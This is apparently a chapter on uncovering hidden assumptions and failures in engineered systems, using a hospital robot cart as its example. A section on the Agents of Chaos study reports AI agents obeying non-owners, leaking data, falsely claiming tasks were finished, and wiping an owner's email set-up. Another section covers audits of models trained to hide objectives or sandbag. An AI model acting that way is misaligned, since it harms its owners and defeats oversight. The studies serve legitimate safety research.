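Abstraction, which means describing a thing by a few of its properties and leaving out the rest, is one of several ways that ordinary design work hides assumptions. An engineer who specifies lanes for a self-driving car without mentioning their width has assumed that the car should behave the same way in lanes of any width. Similarly, rules for city driving usually assume that road users move in only two dimensions.

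Designers also divide the world into separate categories, and some cases may not fit them. A traffic simulation might sort objects into road users and stationary obstacles. A house would normally count as an obstacle, but it isn't stationary when a truck is carrying it down the road. Similarly, if the cart's software has only the states "drawer locked" and "drawer unlocked", it can't represent a drawer that has jammed half-open on a box of syringes.

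A fixed number in a program rests on two assumptions: that the value is right and that the same value works everywhere. The second is harder to notice. A reviewer may well ask whether 60 seconds is the right length of time for the cart's drawer to stay unlocked, but is less likely to ask whether the emergency department and a quiet ward at night should have the same limit.

The hardest assumptions to find concern things that are missing. Harel and colleagues point out that an expert examining a diagram may focus on checking what is there, since little in it would remind them of omissions. An outside reviewer may therefore still miss them, and also needs a list of what should be there.

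### Comparing a system's documents with what is known about its domain

Harel and colleagues propose to get that list from general knowledge. The team first collects everything it has on its own system, including requirements, designs and code, as well as the simulator's code, the small print in the user manual, sales brochures, postponed feature requests and videos of trials. It then collects general knowledge about the domain from textbooks, regulations, industry standards, documents on competing products and accounts of famous failures. It matches the two collections item by item and looks for gaps in either direction. Anything prominent in the domain but absent from the system's documents is either an oversight or an assumption, and someone has to decide which. Hospital fire regulations cover fire doors in detail, but the cart's documents would mention doors only as things to open by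 radio, so the comparison might find what the guideword table missed.

A team can also generate questions from the structure of the design. For each pair of categories, it can ask whether something could belong to both, and for each change of state, what happens if something interrupts the change halfway. A design with 1,000 named items has 499,500 pairs, which is too many to check one by one, so a tool would have to sample them or pick the suspicious ones.

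The easiest suggestion to follow is to reread explanations. Engineers close some error reports because "everything worked as expected", and salespeople sometimes explain at length where a product should not be used. If a nurse complains that the cart waited ten minutes outside a store room and an engineer replies that it is designed to wait, they have found an assumption they don't share.

Harel and colleagues tried parts of the comparison with GPT-4 in 2023. When they asked it for the assumptions behind the standard formulas for a pendulum, it listed thirteen, including a rigid rod and no friction. It left out that the pivot stays still and that the pendulum swings in a single plane, although it gave both correctly when asked about them directly. They concluded that a reviewing tool should always ask which points are fixed and how many dimensions the problem has. These were single trials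 meant to show that automation was feasible, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

A more recent program deals with written requirements. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

Here W(R) is everything that has to be true for a competent software architect to build R correctly, E(R) is the part that R states, and the backslash means "without". The program picks out suspicious words, uses a language model to identify what each one leaves unstated, offers a human analyst possible answers and rewrites the requirement. For a system that must respond "quickly", it might suggest 200 milliseconds. The researchers tested it on 312 requirements and 847 annotated assumptions. It reached precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.78, compared with 0.41 and 0.53 for a program that looks for vague keywords.

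The program would probably not find the fire doors, though. It returns a requirement unchanged if it detects no ambiguous word, and "The cart shall open automatic doors by radio" has none. It works this way even though Singh and colleagues themselves observe that no linguistic signal marks a missing assumption. The reference answers are also a doubtful standard, because the paper calls the annotation manual but describes a workflow in which a language model writes the assumptions. The scores may therefore partly measure how far one model agrees with another.

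### Examining videos of other systems

Three years after the work on documents, Marron and Harel proposed examining other people's machines. They argue that people criticise a design more freely, and even enjoy doing so, when it is not their own. A criticism can also be useful when it is wrong about the machine being examined. For example, a viewer might wonder whether a drone can tell that a lawn is wet. Even if the drone can, the viewer's own delivery robot may lack that ability.

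They chose video because it shows how a machine interacts with everything around it, and viewers can replay it. The method has six steps:

1. The engineers find videos of varied systems in surroundings related to their own, preferably with some that show the same kind of system in different places. They do not need the specifications.
2. They choose the examiners, who include both people and language models.
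3. Each examiner watches the videos and writes down problems and questions, which Marron and Harel call review points.
4. The engineers compare the reports and ask why one examiner noticed something that another missed. They add the answers to the guidelines for examiners.
5. If the guidelines have improved enough, the examiners watch some of the videos again.
6. The engineers apply the relevant points to their own system's specification, tests and deployment plans, and generalise them where they can.

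Under the guidelines, examiners should assume that the developers tested the machine thoroughly and focus on what they might have missed. They should note how bystanders behave, including whether people start walking in lanes when they share a corridor with robotic carts. They should look for actions that go well once but could cause trouble if the machine repeated them, such as stepping off a loading platform before the platform has fully stopped. They should write down anything that bothers them, even if they can't yet say why.

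One of the videos shows a humanoid robot working in an industrial plant. A language model's question about it was whether the robot confirmed that a valve had closed or only made the movements to close it. The general question is whether a machine checks the result of each action. The cart's designers could ask whether the cart checks which floor it has reached in the lift or only that the doors have opened. Questions from models shown drones delivering parcels included how a drone would know if a parcel had blown away or landed on a lawn sprinkler. For a robot that kills weeds with a laser, a model's question was how the robot checks its own work, since heat damage in plants takes a while to show.

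Marron and Harel compared their own examinations of several videos with those of two models, ChatGPT 6 at its "Instant" setting and Claude Opus 5.5. The models typically raised 10 to 20 points, including some that people had not noticed at first. They missed some brief events because, to save resources, they sampled frames at fixed intervals, such as one per second. At a higher sampling rate, they detected one of the robot's joints turning more than 360 degrees, which students had noticed earlier.

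Marron and Harel judged every point relevant and none extremely unlikely, which is remarkable, but they don't say how they would have recognised an irrelevant point. A search for surprises should produce an occasional far-fetched scenario, so the lack of any may mean that the two models were too cautious. The models first watched a video without the guidelines, then reported additional points when they watched it again with them, but a second viewing without the guidelines might also have produced some.

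The examples support the claim that outsiders notice things. A high-school student who watched an early demonstration of a robot handing over an object asked how the robot knew when to let go, which researchers now study as a problem in its own right. But nobody showed the same videos to the robots' designers, who may have noticed the same things. No team has yet used the method on a real project, though Marron and Harel plan to evaluate this. It is therefore unknown whether the last step works, for example whether a point about a weeding robot would lead a team to change the design of a cart.

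### How well language models analyse hazards

These methods use language models for much of the work, and researchers have tested such models as hazard analysts for several years. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found ChatGPT too unreliable to carry out STPA without human help (STPA is a method for analysing how control of a system can fail), but thought that with careful design it might outperform experts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on the subject and found that most researchers had tried the models on small or public examples.

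In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used industrial work on a much larger scale, collecting 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers had analysed in workshops for the car industry. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force nobody asked for, but the traffic, weather and road differ. The model receives the malfunction and the scene. It first describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Then it rates exposure (how likely a car is to be in such a scene), severity (how badly people could be hurt) and controllability (how well those involved could avoid the harm). A table in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level, QM, requires only ordinary quality management. Above it are A, B, C and D, with D the strictest.

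The researchers tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, giving them three solved examples with each case. They scored the safety levels by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each level and then averages across levels, so that rare levels count as much as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.261 out of a possible 1. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

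Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made their ratings worse by leading them to underestimate the risk. With written reasoning, they put 41.0% of the cases that belonged in levels A to C into QM, compared with 14.9% without it. A manufacturer that relied on these ratings would leave out the special safety requirements those cases needed.

The models may have scored low partly because they didn't know the company's conventions. Exposure and controllability are matters of judgement, and three examples show little of how a company judges them. Two engineers who independently reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the answers. Checking existing answers makes agreement easier, but the models' scores are still far below that level.

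Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards much better than they rate them, but their results only partly support this. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the engineers'. The researchers had first checked its scores against those of human experts. The models usually scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events that leads to the accident was 0.2. Wu and colleagues explain that models tend to leave out details such as a bend or a slippery surface. In their example, the engineers described a collision on a downhill road and the model described one on a straight road. But the scene as printed does not mention a hill, so the model may have lost marks for not guessing there was one.

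Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, studied how much the choice of model matters. Their software leads a language model through STPA. The model names the controllers and their commands, and the software then creates a slot for each way each command could be unsafe, so the model cannot skip any. They tested models from five companies on an emergency brake, a drug infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The longer list may just be wordier, but a hospital that used only one model could get about a quarter of the suggestions it would have got from another.

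Counts varied less between runs of the same model. The researchers ran four of the models three times on each system, with settings meant to reduce randomness. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of the average. The exception was DeepSeek-V3 on the drone, at 24%. Runs with similar counts can still differ in content. The consistency of the themes that came up ranged from 0.48 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

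The measured agreement between two models depends heavily on how their answers are matched. In an analysis of their own software, Tetteh and colleagues compared the unsafe commands from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Matching by shared words gave 22% agreement, while matching by similar meaning gave 75%. Both models come from OpenAI, and they published no such figures for the five companies' models on the three machines.

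The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as inventing a safety standard or skipping a controller. Adding 21 specific rules for safety analysis to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. The scores reflect the researchers' own idea of a safe answer, and no practising safety engineer has yet scored the same analyses.

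### Whether the models find anything new

*ARGOS* (2026), which proposes a method for household and other general-purpose robots, objects that most tools of this kind take a fixed list of functions and retrieve the associated risks from historical data, where a designer could have looked them up.

The objection matters less than it seems for hidden assumptions. Anyone who has worked nights in a hospital knows that fire doors get propped open, but the cart's designers did not. A model that repeats what porters and fire inspectors have known for decades would help the designers. The objection is much more serious for events that nobody has recorded, such as the first encounter with a new kind of cleaning robot.

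Gangopadhyay and colleagues found that studies repeatedly reported language models missing rare hazards and producing generic or duplicate entries. They also warn that the public test cases may have been in the models' training data. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) acknowledges this risk for its own tests, which used examples from the standard STPA handbook.

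Several of the larger studies could not have detected a new hazard if a model had found one. *SAFARI* gives the model the malfunction and scores its answers by how closely they resemble the engineers' answers, so a correct hazard that the engineers overlooked would count as a mistake. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, generate accident scenarios from reports that pilots and controllers send to NASA. They use "novel" to mean a plausible new combination of known factors and exclude previously unknown failure modes. They measure realism by how closely a scenario resembles a real report that the model has not seen. This is a sensible check against nonsense, but it also gives original scenarios lower scores.

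Tetteh and colleagues come closer to claiming discovery. Two models analysed a code-review tool and raised eight hazards typical of AI tools, including unrecorded changes of model version. The tool's description didn't mention several of these hazards, but the prompt contained eight principles that spelled them out. Under the same prompt, the models did not apply the principles to the braking system, apart from one false alarm. They therefore seem able to identify where a known hazard applies, which is useful but different from finding a new one.

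The most direct evidence comes from a cancer hospital in Texas, where Nair, Court and colleagues studied software that plans radiation treatment automatically (*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2026). Experts had already analysed the software twice, listing 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and later 290 for the wider system. Staff who knew the software well then questioned four language models, each in their own way, and collected 190 suggestions. They discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates. The remaining 79 appeared in neither earlier analysis.

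Three of the 79 exceeded the earlier study's threshold for high risk, and all three concern responsibility: users skip a quality check, silently leave it to somebody else, or never assign anyone to do it. The hidden assumption in each is that someone else is checking. The first may not be new, since one of the earlier analyses already listed quality checks that nobody performed because users trusted the automated plan too much. Nair and colleagues argue that the new entry has a different cause, which is that users think the software or a colleague has already done the check, but many engineers would treat the two as one hazard.

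The models also rated the new failures as much riskier than the experts did, with an average risk priority number of 110 compared with 36, mainly because they considered the failures more severe and harder to detect. A model and the experts agreed on which of two failures was riskier about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. In *SAFARI*, by contrast, the models often rated serious hazards too low, so an engineer cannot correct the ratings by simply scaling them down.

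It is hard to tell how much the models contributed, because the staff guided them through repeated questions and no comparison group spent the same hours thinking without a model. The original objection also remains partly unanswered. Nair and colleagues report that they removed failures already on the earlier lists, but the 44, 67 and 79 add up to exactly 190, which means the total includes no removed failures. Presumably they removed the known failures before counting, so nobody can work out from the published numbers what share of the models' suggestions merely repeated what the experts had written.

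Nair and colleagues showed the ten highest-rated new failures to two groups of users in South Africa. The users found several plausible, but had not seen most of them in practice and thought existing checks would catch some. They were most concerned that a colleague might believe the software had already checked everything.

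## Challenging people and algorithms to make the system fail

People can doubt that a failure on a list could happen, as the South African users did. If a visitor takes a syringe out of the hospital cart's locked drawer while the designers watch, they have seen that the failure is possible and can turn to fixing the lock.

People who are rewarded for causing a failure also look for failures in different places from the people who built the machine. For example, a designer tests the cart's lock with valid and invalid badges, while a teenager offered £100 for opening a drawer may cut the cart's power or follow a nurse until she turns her back.

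Proving that a system can fail also takes much less testing than proving that it is safe. One collision proves that the cart can hit someone, whereas thousands of hours of driving without a collision would still leave some doubt about whether it ever will. For this reason, in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited people to break AI agents and did not try to estimate how often the agents fail.

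### Paying strangers to fool a program

Some failures are so rare that ordinary inspection hardly ever finds them. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a program that detects hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the program classifies 95% of pages of either kind correctly. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the program misses one of them. An inspector would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also find about 1,000 harmless pages flagged by mistake.

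The researchers paid people to look for the mistakes instead. Their workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks to anyone, and separate judges whom the researchers trusted confirmed each mistake. The challenge covered the hate-speech program and another that looks for adult content. It took four attempts to get the rules right:

1. Workers submitted web addresses and received a bonus for each confirmed mistake. The judges took anything from a few minutes to a few hours, so the workers could not tell whether they were doing well.
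2. The system showed the program's verdict at once and credited a provisional bonus. Workers then mainly sent harmless pages that the program had flagged, because these are much easier to find than hate speech that it has missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the program was wrong.
3. The researchers split the challenge into one task for offensive pages that passed as harmless and another for the reverse. The system could now reject many useless submissions automatically.
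4. They tied the bonus to the program's confidence in its answer.

Under the final rules, a worker earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents more for each page that the program misclassified. The bonus was the full 50 cents for a mistake made with close to 100% confidence and proportionally less for one made with 75% confidence. Workers also earned a small bonus for a page that the program classified correctly but with only 60% confidence. The researchers most wanted confident mistakes, because developers can already find the doubtful cases by sorting the output by confidence.

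They compared the workers with inspectors who checked a sample of the program's output. The sample contained equal numbers of pages from each confidence band, which turns up more mistakes than a random sample. For adult content, the program was wrong on 16% of the sampled pages and on more than 25% of the pages workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. In a quarter of the mistakes the workers found, the program had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence.

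When Attenberg and his co-authors trained a new program on these mistakes alone, it learned to tell the offensive pages from the harmless ones quite well, so the pages must have had something in common. A program trained on the workers' finds did poorly on the inspectors' finds, and vice versa, so a developer would want to use both methods.

The percentages probably overstate how good the workers were at finding mistakes, though. Workers saw the program's decision before choosing what to submit, so they could drop the pages it got right, while the inspectors had to judge every page in their sample. The paper does not report how many pages workers looked at and discarded, or compare the cost per mistake of each method.

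### Rules for a challenge on the ward

A hospital could copy much of this for the cart, but it would need a different measure of severity, because the software's confidence in a mistake doesn't measure the harm the mistake could do. The cart might stop needlessly when its software is 100% confident that a balloon is a wall, or drive on when it is only 60% confident that a child's sleeve is a shadow. The hospital should base payment on harm, which it has to rate itself.

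A fixed price per failure also rewards repetition. A worker who finds one website that fools the program can submit twenty pages from it. The hospital could avoid this with a rule such as

payment = £100 × severity ÷ n

where severity runs from 0 to 1 and n counts how many times anyone has reported that kind of failure, including this time. The first person to make the cart block a fire exit (severity 0.8, say) would get £80 and the second £40. Someone has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind, and the players will certainly dispute some of those decisions.

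The hospital should also define failure before anyone starts. People would argue over "the cart behaves oddly", but a judge can easily rule on "a drawer opens without a badge" or "the moving cart touches a dummy". The judge should have no stake in the design and should repeat each failure before paying, to guard against cheating and flukes. The players should include night porters, who know the ward's routines, and strangers who don't know how people normally treat the cart. All of this can take place on an empty ward with sweets in the drawers.

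Google ran a similar open competition, CATS4ML, to find failures in image-recognition programs. Until April 2021, researchers and developers anywhere could enter by searching an existing public collection for pictures that programs would mislabel, using 24 chosen labels (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021, *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*). An entry scored if human raters disagreed with the average verdict of several programs. Google wanted unaltered photographs because doctored ones show only the effect of deliberate manipulation. The competition drew 13,000 submissions, according to *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, and the organisers used them to describe common failure modes and build a test set for later programs.

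Players can also get a hint about where to look. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program first finds simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident answers. Workers then see one rule and try to find a case that contradicts it. For the cart, a rule might be "anything that doesn't move for ten seconds is furniture", and most players would soon think of a patient asleep in a wheelchair.

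### Two weeks of attacks on AI agents

Shapira and colleagues ran a much looser challenge. They set up six AI agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and a long-term memory. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, access to email and a chat server, and permission to run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each also had an owner, the person entitled to direct it. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. A known weakness of language models, such as making up facts, counted as a failure only if it affected the safety or security of someone who used the agent.

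The paper describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, wasted computing resources and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Several reported that they had finished a task when they had not. In one case, a researcher who was not the owner got an agent to agree to keep a secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the email program.

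A team using a guideword table might well have listed "the agent leaks a secret" and "the agent deletes something it shouldn't", but it is much less likely to have listed an agent that destroys its owner's property in a failed attempt to protect a stranger's secret. Each element is familiar, but they combined only after the researcher kept pressing the agent to delete the email.

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that the agents resisted, including a request to help forge the sender of an email. The eleven failures and five resisted attempts can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers chose which cases to write up. The players came from the researchers' own laboratory and its collaborators, so they were not complete outsiders. The agents also had unusually few restrictions, and some had administrator rights. Tighter restrictions would prevent some of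 these failures, but probably not the ones in which an agent obeys the wrong person.

AI agents can now do some of the attacking as well. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports automated attacks on widely used agents, carried out in sealed-off test environments, to find weaknesses that recur across agents.

### Looking for a flaw that somebody planted

If twenty people attack a system and find nothing, either it has few weaknesses or they are bad at finding them. One way to tell is to give the searchers a system in which another team has hidden a flaw. (Engineers also plant faults to estimate how many real ones remain, which is a harder problem.)

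In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it. The fourth could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

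Every team in that exercise examined a flawed model, so the result does not show how often they would have accused a harmless one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added harmless models to find out. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one can. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion. A second team of the same size had to identify the sandbagging models, and a referee enforced the rules.

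In the first round, the investigators had 160 working hours and could question the models and examine their internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless models. In the second round, they had another 80 hours, could also train the models, and got two right. The paper calls this worse than chance, but five models are too few to measure anyone's skill, since tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time. The three false accusations are more instructive because they show how easily investigators who expect a flaw can mistake a harmless oddity for one.

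Training the models on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers to full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the investigators could remove sandbagging more reliably than they could detect it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations, and trained them not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best extra tool, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. This is a lenient measure because each model had only one hidden behaviour,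 so a developer who received the ten guesses might have to follow up nine false leads.

No single search method was best for every behaviour. When the agent could also read conversations that an automated auditing program called Petri had held with the models, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 through conversation alone. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, the agent succeeded 37 times with Petri's conversations and 60 times through conversation alone. A team that can run two searches should probably use a different method for each.

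### Three tasks for an algorithm

People get bored and cannot repeat an attack with the timing changed by a tenth of a second, but a program can run a simulator thousands of times overnight and change one detail each time.

The mathematics needs four symbols. A disturbance is anything that varies outside the designers' control, such as a visitor's next step or an error in a laser reading, and x is the whole sequence of disturbances in one run. The likelihood of that sequence is p(x). The simulator, f, turns x into a record of what happened, f(x). The safety requirement is ψ (psi), for example "the moving cart never touches a person", and f(x) ∉ ψ means that the run broke it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

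- Find any failure: find an x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Find the most likely failure: find the x with the highest p(x) among those for which f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Estimate the probability of failure: P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]. The term in square brackets is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and E is its average over runs drawn according to p.

Suppose exactly three sequences make the cart hit somebody, with probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Finding any of them completes the first task, but the second requires finding the 1-in-1,000 sequence. The answer to the third is the sum of the three probabilities, 0.001101, or about 1 in 908. An engineer can learn a lot from any failure early in a project, while whoever approves the cart for use needs the total probability.

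A blind search would waste nearly all its runs on uneventful trips. Search programs therefore score each run by how close it came to failure. For collisions, the usual score is the smallest distance between the two objects during the run. A run in which the cart missed a visitor by ten centimetres is a better starting point for further search than one in which it missed by three metres. A search that finds no failures may still have missed some.

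### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set a learning program to work on the second task. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search has five steps:

1. The simulator places two aircraft on courses that are likely to bring them together.
2. The learning program chooses the next disturbance, which here is how the pilots fly when they are not following the system's advice.
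3. The simulator moves forward by one second and reports how likely that disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the aircraft came.
4. The program receives a reward. At the end of the run it starts again from the beginning, mostly repeating choices that earned high rewards and sometimes trying new ones.
5. After 2,000 runs, it returns the run with the highest total reward.

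The reward depends on where the run stands:

- R, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in situation s

The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. For example, two steps with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.1 earn log 0.5 + log 0.1, which equals log 0.05. So among runs that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total. The bonus must be large enough that an unlikely failure earns more than a likely near miss.

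The researchers could run ACAS X but could not see its internal state. The learning program worked around this by choosing the seeds (starting values) of the simulator's random number generator. It could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds.

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The encounters were likely to go wrong from the start, and the program then chose the most awkward flying it could, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

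In some of the three-aircraft failures, every aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb. The system directed all three to keep the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The search had found a real weakness in the design, but the developers already knew about it and were working on it.

Another version of the method searches for encounters in which one system fails and another does not. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with its predecessor. The hospital could use this before every software update to look for corridor scenes that the cart handled with the old software but does not handle with the new.

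### Sampling many failures at once

A designer who repairs the most likely failure still knows nothing about the others. Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, draw a varied collection of failures instead. Their program picks each set of disturbances, y, in proportion to

p(y) × e^J(y)

where p(y) is its likelihood, J(y) is the cost of what happens, and e is about 2.718. Suppose one set of disturbances has a likelihood of 0.01 and a cost of 5, and another has a likelihood of 0.1 and a cost of 2. The formula gives 1.48 for the first and 0.74 for the second, so the collection will contain about two of the first for every one of the second. A program that looked only for the maximum would never report the second.

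The program samples by making small random changes to y. It always accepts a change that raises the score, and accepts other changes only some of the time. Because it sometimes accepts a worse score, it can move from one failure to another. If the simulator can also calculate how the cost changes with each disturbance, the program biases its changes towards higher scores and usually reaches them faster.

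The same procedure repairs the design. In each round, the program samples new designs that do well against the current failures and picks the best one. It then samples new failures of that design, since the repair may have introduced a different weakness.

According to MIT News' *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission*, the idea came partly from the February 2021 winter storm that left more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses without power. Dawson and Fan tried the method on simulated electricity networks, the larger of which had 80 transmission lines. Conventional searches identified one line as the most vulnerable. The sampling program found that if a second line also failed, the whole network could black out.

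A computer could have found that pair by trying all 3,160 pairs of lines, so this result alone does not show that the method is needed. But trying every combination would be harder in a network of 10,000 lines, which has about 50 million pairs, or when lines can be partly working, as the simulation allowed.

A comparison with random tests is better evidence. Dawson and Fan tested each method's design against 100,000 random disturbances. For the electricity network and a formation of drones, two conventional methods indicated that their designs would survive every failure they had predicted, but the random tests produced many bad outcomes. The sampling method's predictions matched the worst of the random tests much better. Dawson and Fan also reproduced a predicted failure with a real robot arm, which knocked over a bottle it was supposed to push aside.

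### Contrived failures

Engineers often object that an attacker finds contrived failures. For example, another driver can always swerve into a self-driving car at the last moment, and no change to the car's software would prevent the crash. Lee and colleagues give almost the same example as their reason for weighting failures by likelihood.

The objection is serious for accidents, but much less so for failures that somebody might cause on purpose. A thief who wants the medicines will arrange whatever unlikely sequence of events opens the drawer, so the likelihood of that sequence on an ordinary day hardly matters.

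Weighting by likelihood does not fully solve this problem, because the most likely failure can still be absurd. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. They asked the program for 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to the front car after it had stopped. The reward included a penalty for unlikely behaviour, but the penalty for ending a run without a failure was at least 10,000 points, so strange behaviour that led to a failure still scored better than finding no failure.

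The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a bonus for novelty, based on the average distance between the paths in a new failure and those in earlier ones. With this bonus, the 25 failures included 4 in which the front car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. If only failures that the cars could have avoided count as relevant, the share of relevant failures rose from zero to 40%.

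The second remedy, which they tested separately with one car and one pedestrian, was to count a collision only if the car had broken a set of safe-driving rules. In most of the collisions this search found, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. Filtering collisions by fault would work poorly in a hospital, though. If a confused patient walks into the cart while it is stationary, nobody will blame the software, but the hospital would still want to know that the cart has a sharp corner.

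A deeper weakness is that somebody has to supply the likelihoods. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, assumed that a pedestrian on average keeps walking in the same direction at the same speed, wherever the car is. They acknowledged that real pedestrians may respond to the car and left a more realistic model for later. Even good data solve only part of the problem. The aircraft study took its two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar records of all US airspace. The study still concluded that some of the sudden manoeuvres it found are even rarer than the model predicts, because real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out.

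The assumption in the electricity study is more worrying because it may hide the most important failures. Dawson and Fan gave each line a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, so the probability of two particular lines failing together is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. But a storm that brings down one line may well bring down its neighbour. If the second line fails half the time when the first does, the probability of both failing is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 1 in 40. A program that assumes independence would give this double failure a tenth of the correct weight.

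As a precaution, testers can repeat the search with several sets of likelihoods and start with the failures that appear under all of them. The hospital can also replace some guesses with counts, for example by recording for a week how often people step backwards into the corridor. Counting will not help with the dazzling laser on the cleaning robot that another company launches four years later. That laser has a likelihood of zero in every search unless somebody adds it to the simulator.

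## Moving the system to a harder environment

The designers could test the cart in a warehouse where several makes of robot already share the aisles, instead of waiting for the cleaning robot. Other robots' lasers would shine into the cart's scanner on the first morning.

The warehouse is a harder environment, meaning a related setting with more variety, more actors or tighter limits than the intended one. A difficulty that is rare in one place may be routine in another, so designers meet it while they can still change the machine. Suppose a slippery patch turns up on the cart's route once in 2,000 hours of driving in the hospital and once in 20 hours in a factory. If the patches turn up at random, the chance of meeting at least one during a trial is

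P = 1 − e^(−rT)

where r is the average number of patches per hour and T is the length of the trial in hours. For a trial of 40 hours, P is about 2% in the hospital and 86% in the factory.

A harder environment increases the frequency of combinations of rare conditions even more than that of each condition alone. Two independent conditions that each occur 1% of the time coincide 0.01% of the time. If a harder setting raises each to 20%, they coincide 4% of the time, which is 400 times as often. The technique should therefore be especially good at finding familiar events in unfamiliar combinations, which a team tends to miss when it works through a list one item at a time.

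Designers can imagine the machine in a harder environment or test it there. Imagining the move takes an afternoon and can be done before the machine exists, but it finds only the failures that the participants can work out. A real trial can produce failures that none of them would have thought of, but it needs a working machine, a site whose owner agrees, people to supervise and money for repairs.

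### Imagining the move

Marron and colleagues give the technique one sentence, with the suburban car in a crowded medieval alley as their first example. They leave the details to the reader, but the technique seems to need three steps:

1. List what makes the new setting harder.
2. For each item on the list, work out how the system would fail there if nobody changed it.
3. Ask which of those conditions could also occur in the intended environment, however rarely, and drop the rest.

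In the alley, people walk down the middle of the road with their backs to the car, no kerb separates the road from the pavement, café tables narrow the way, and the car has no room to turn round. If it waits for the road to clear, it might not move until evening. The team then asks when a suburb has similar conditions. On Halloween, children in dark costumes fill the road for two hours. At a street party, neighbours put tables in the road, and after heavy snow nobody can see the kerb. The team drops the alley's stone steps because the suburb has nothing like them.

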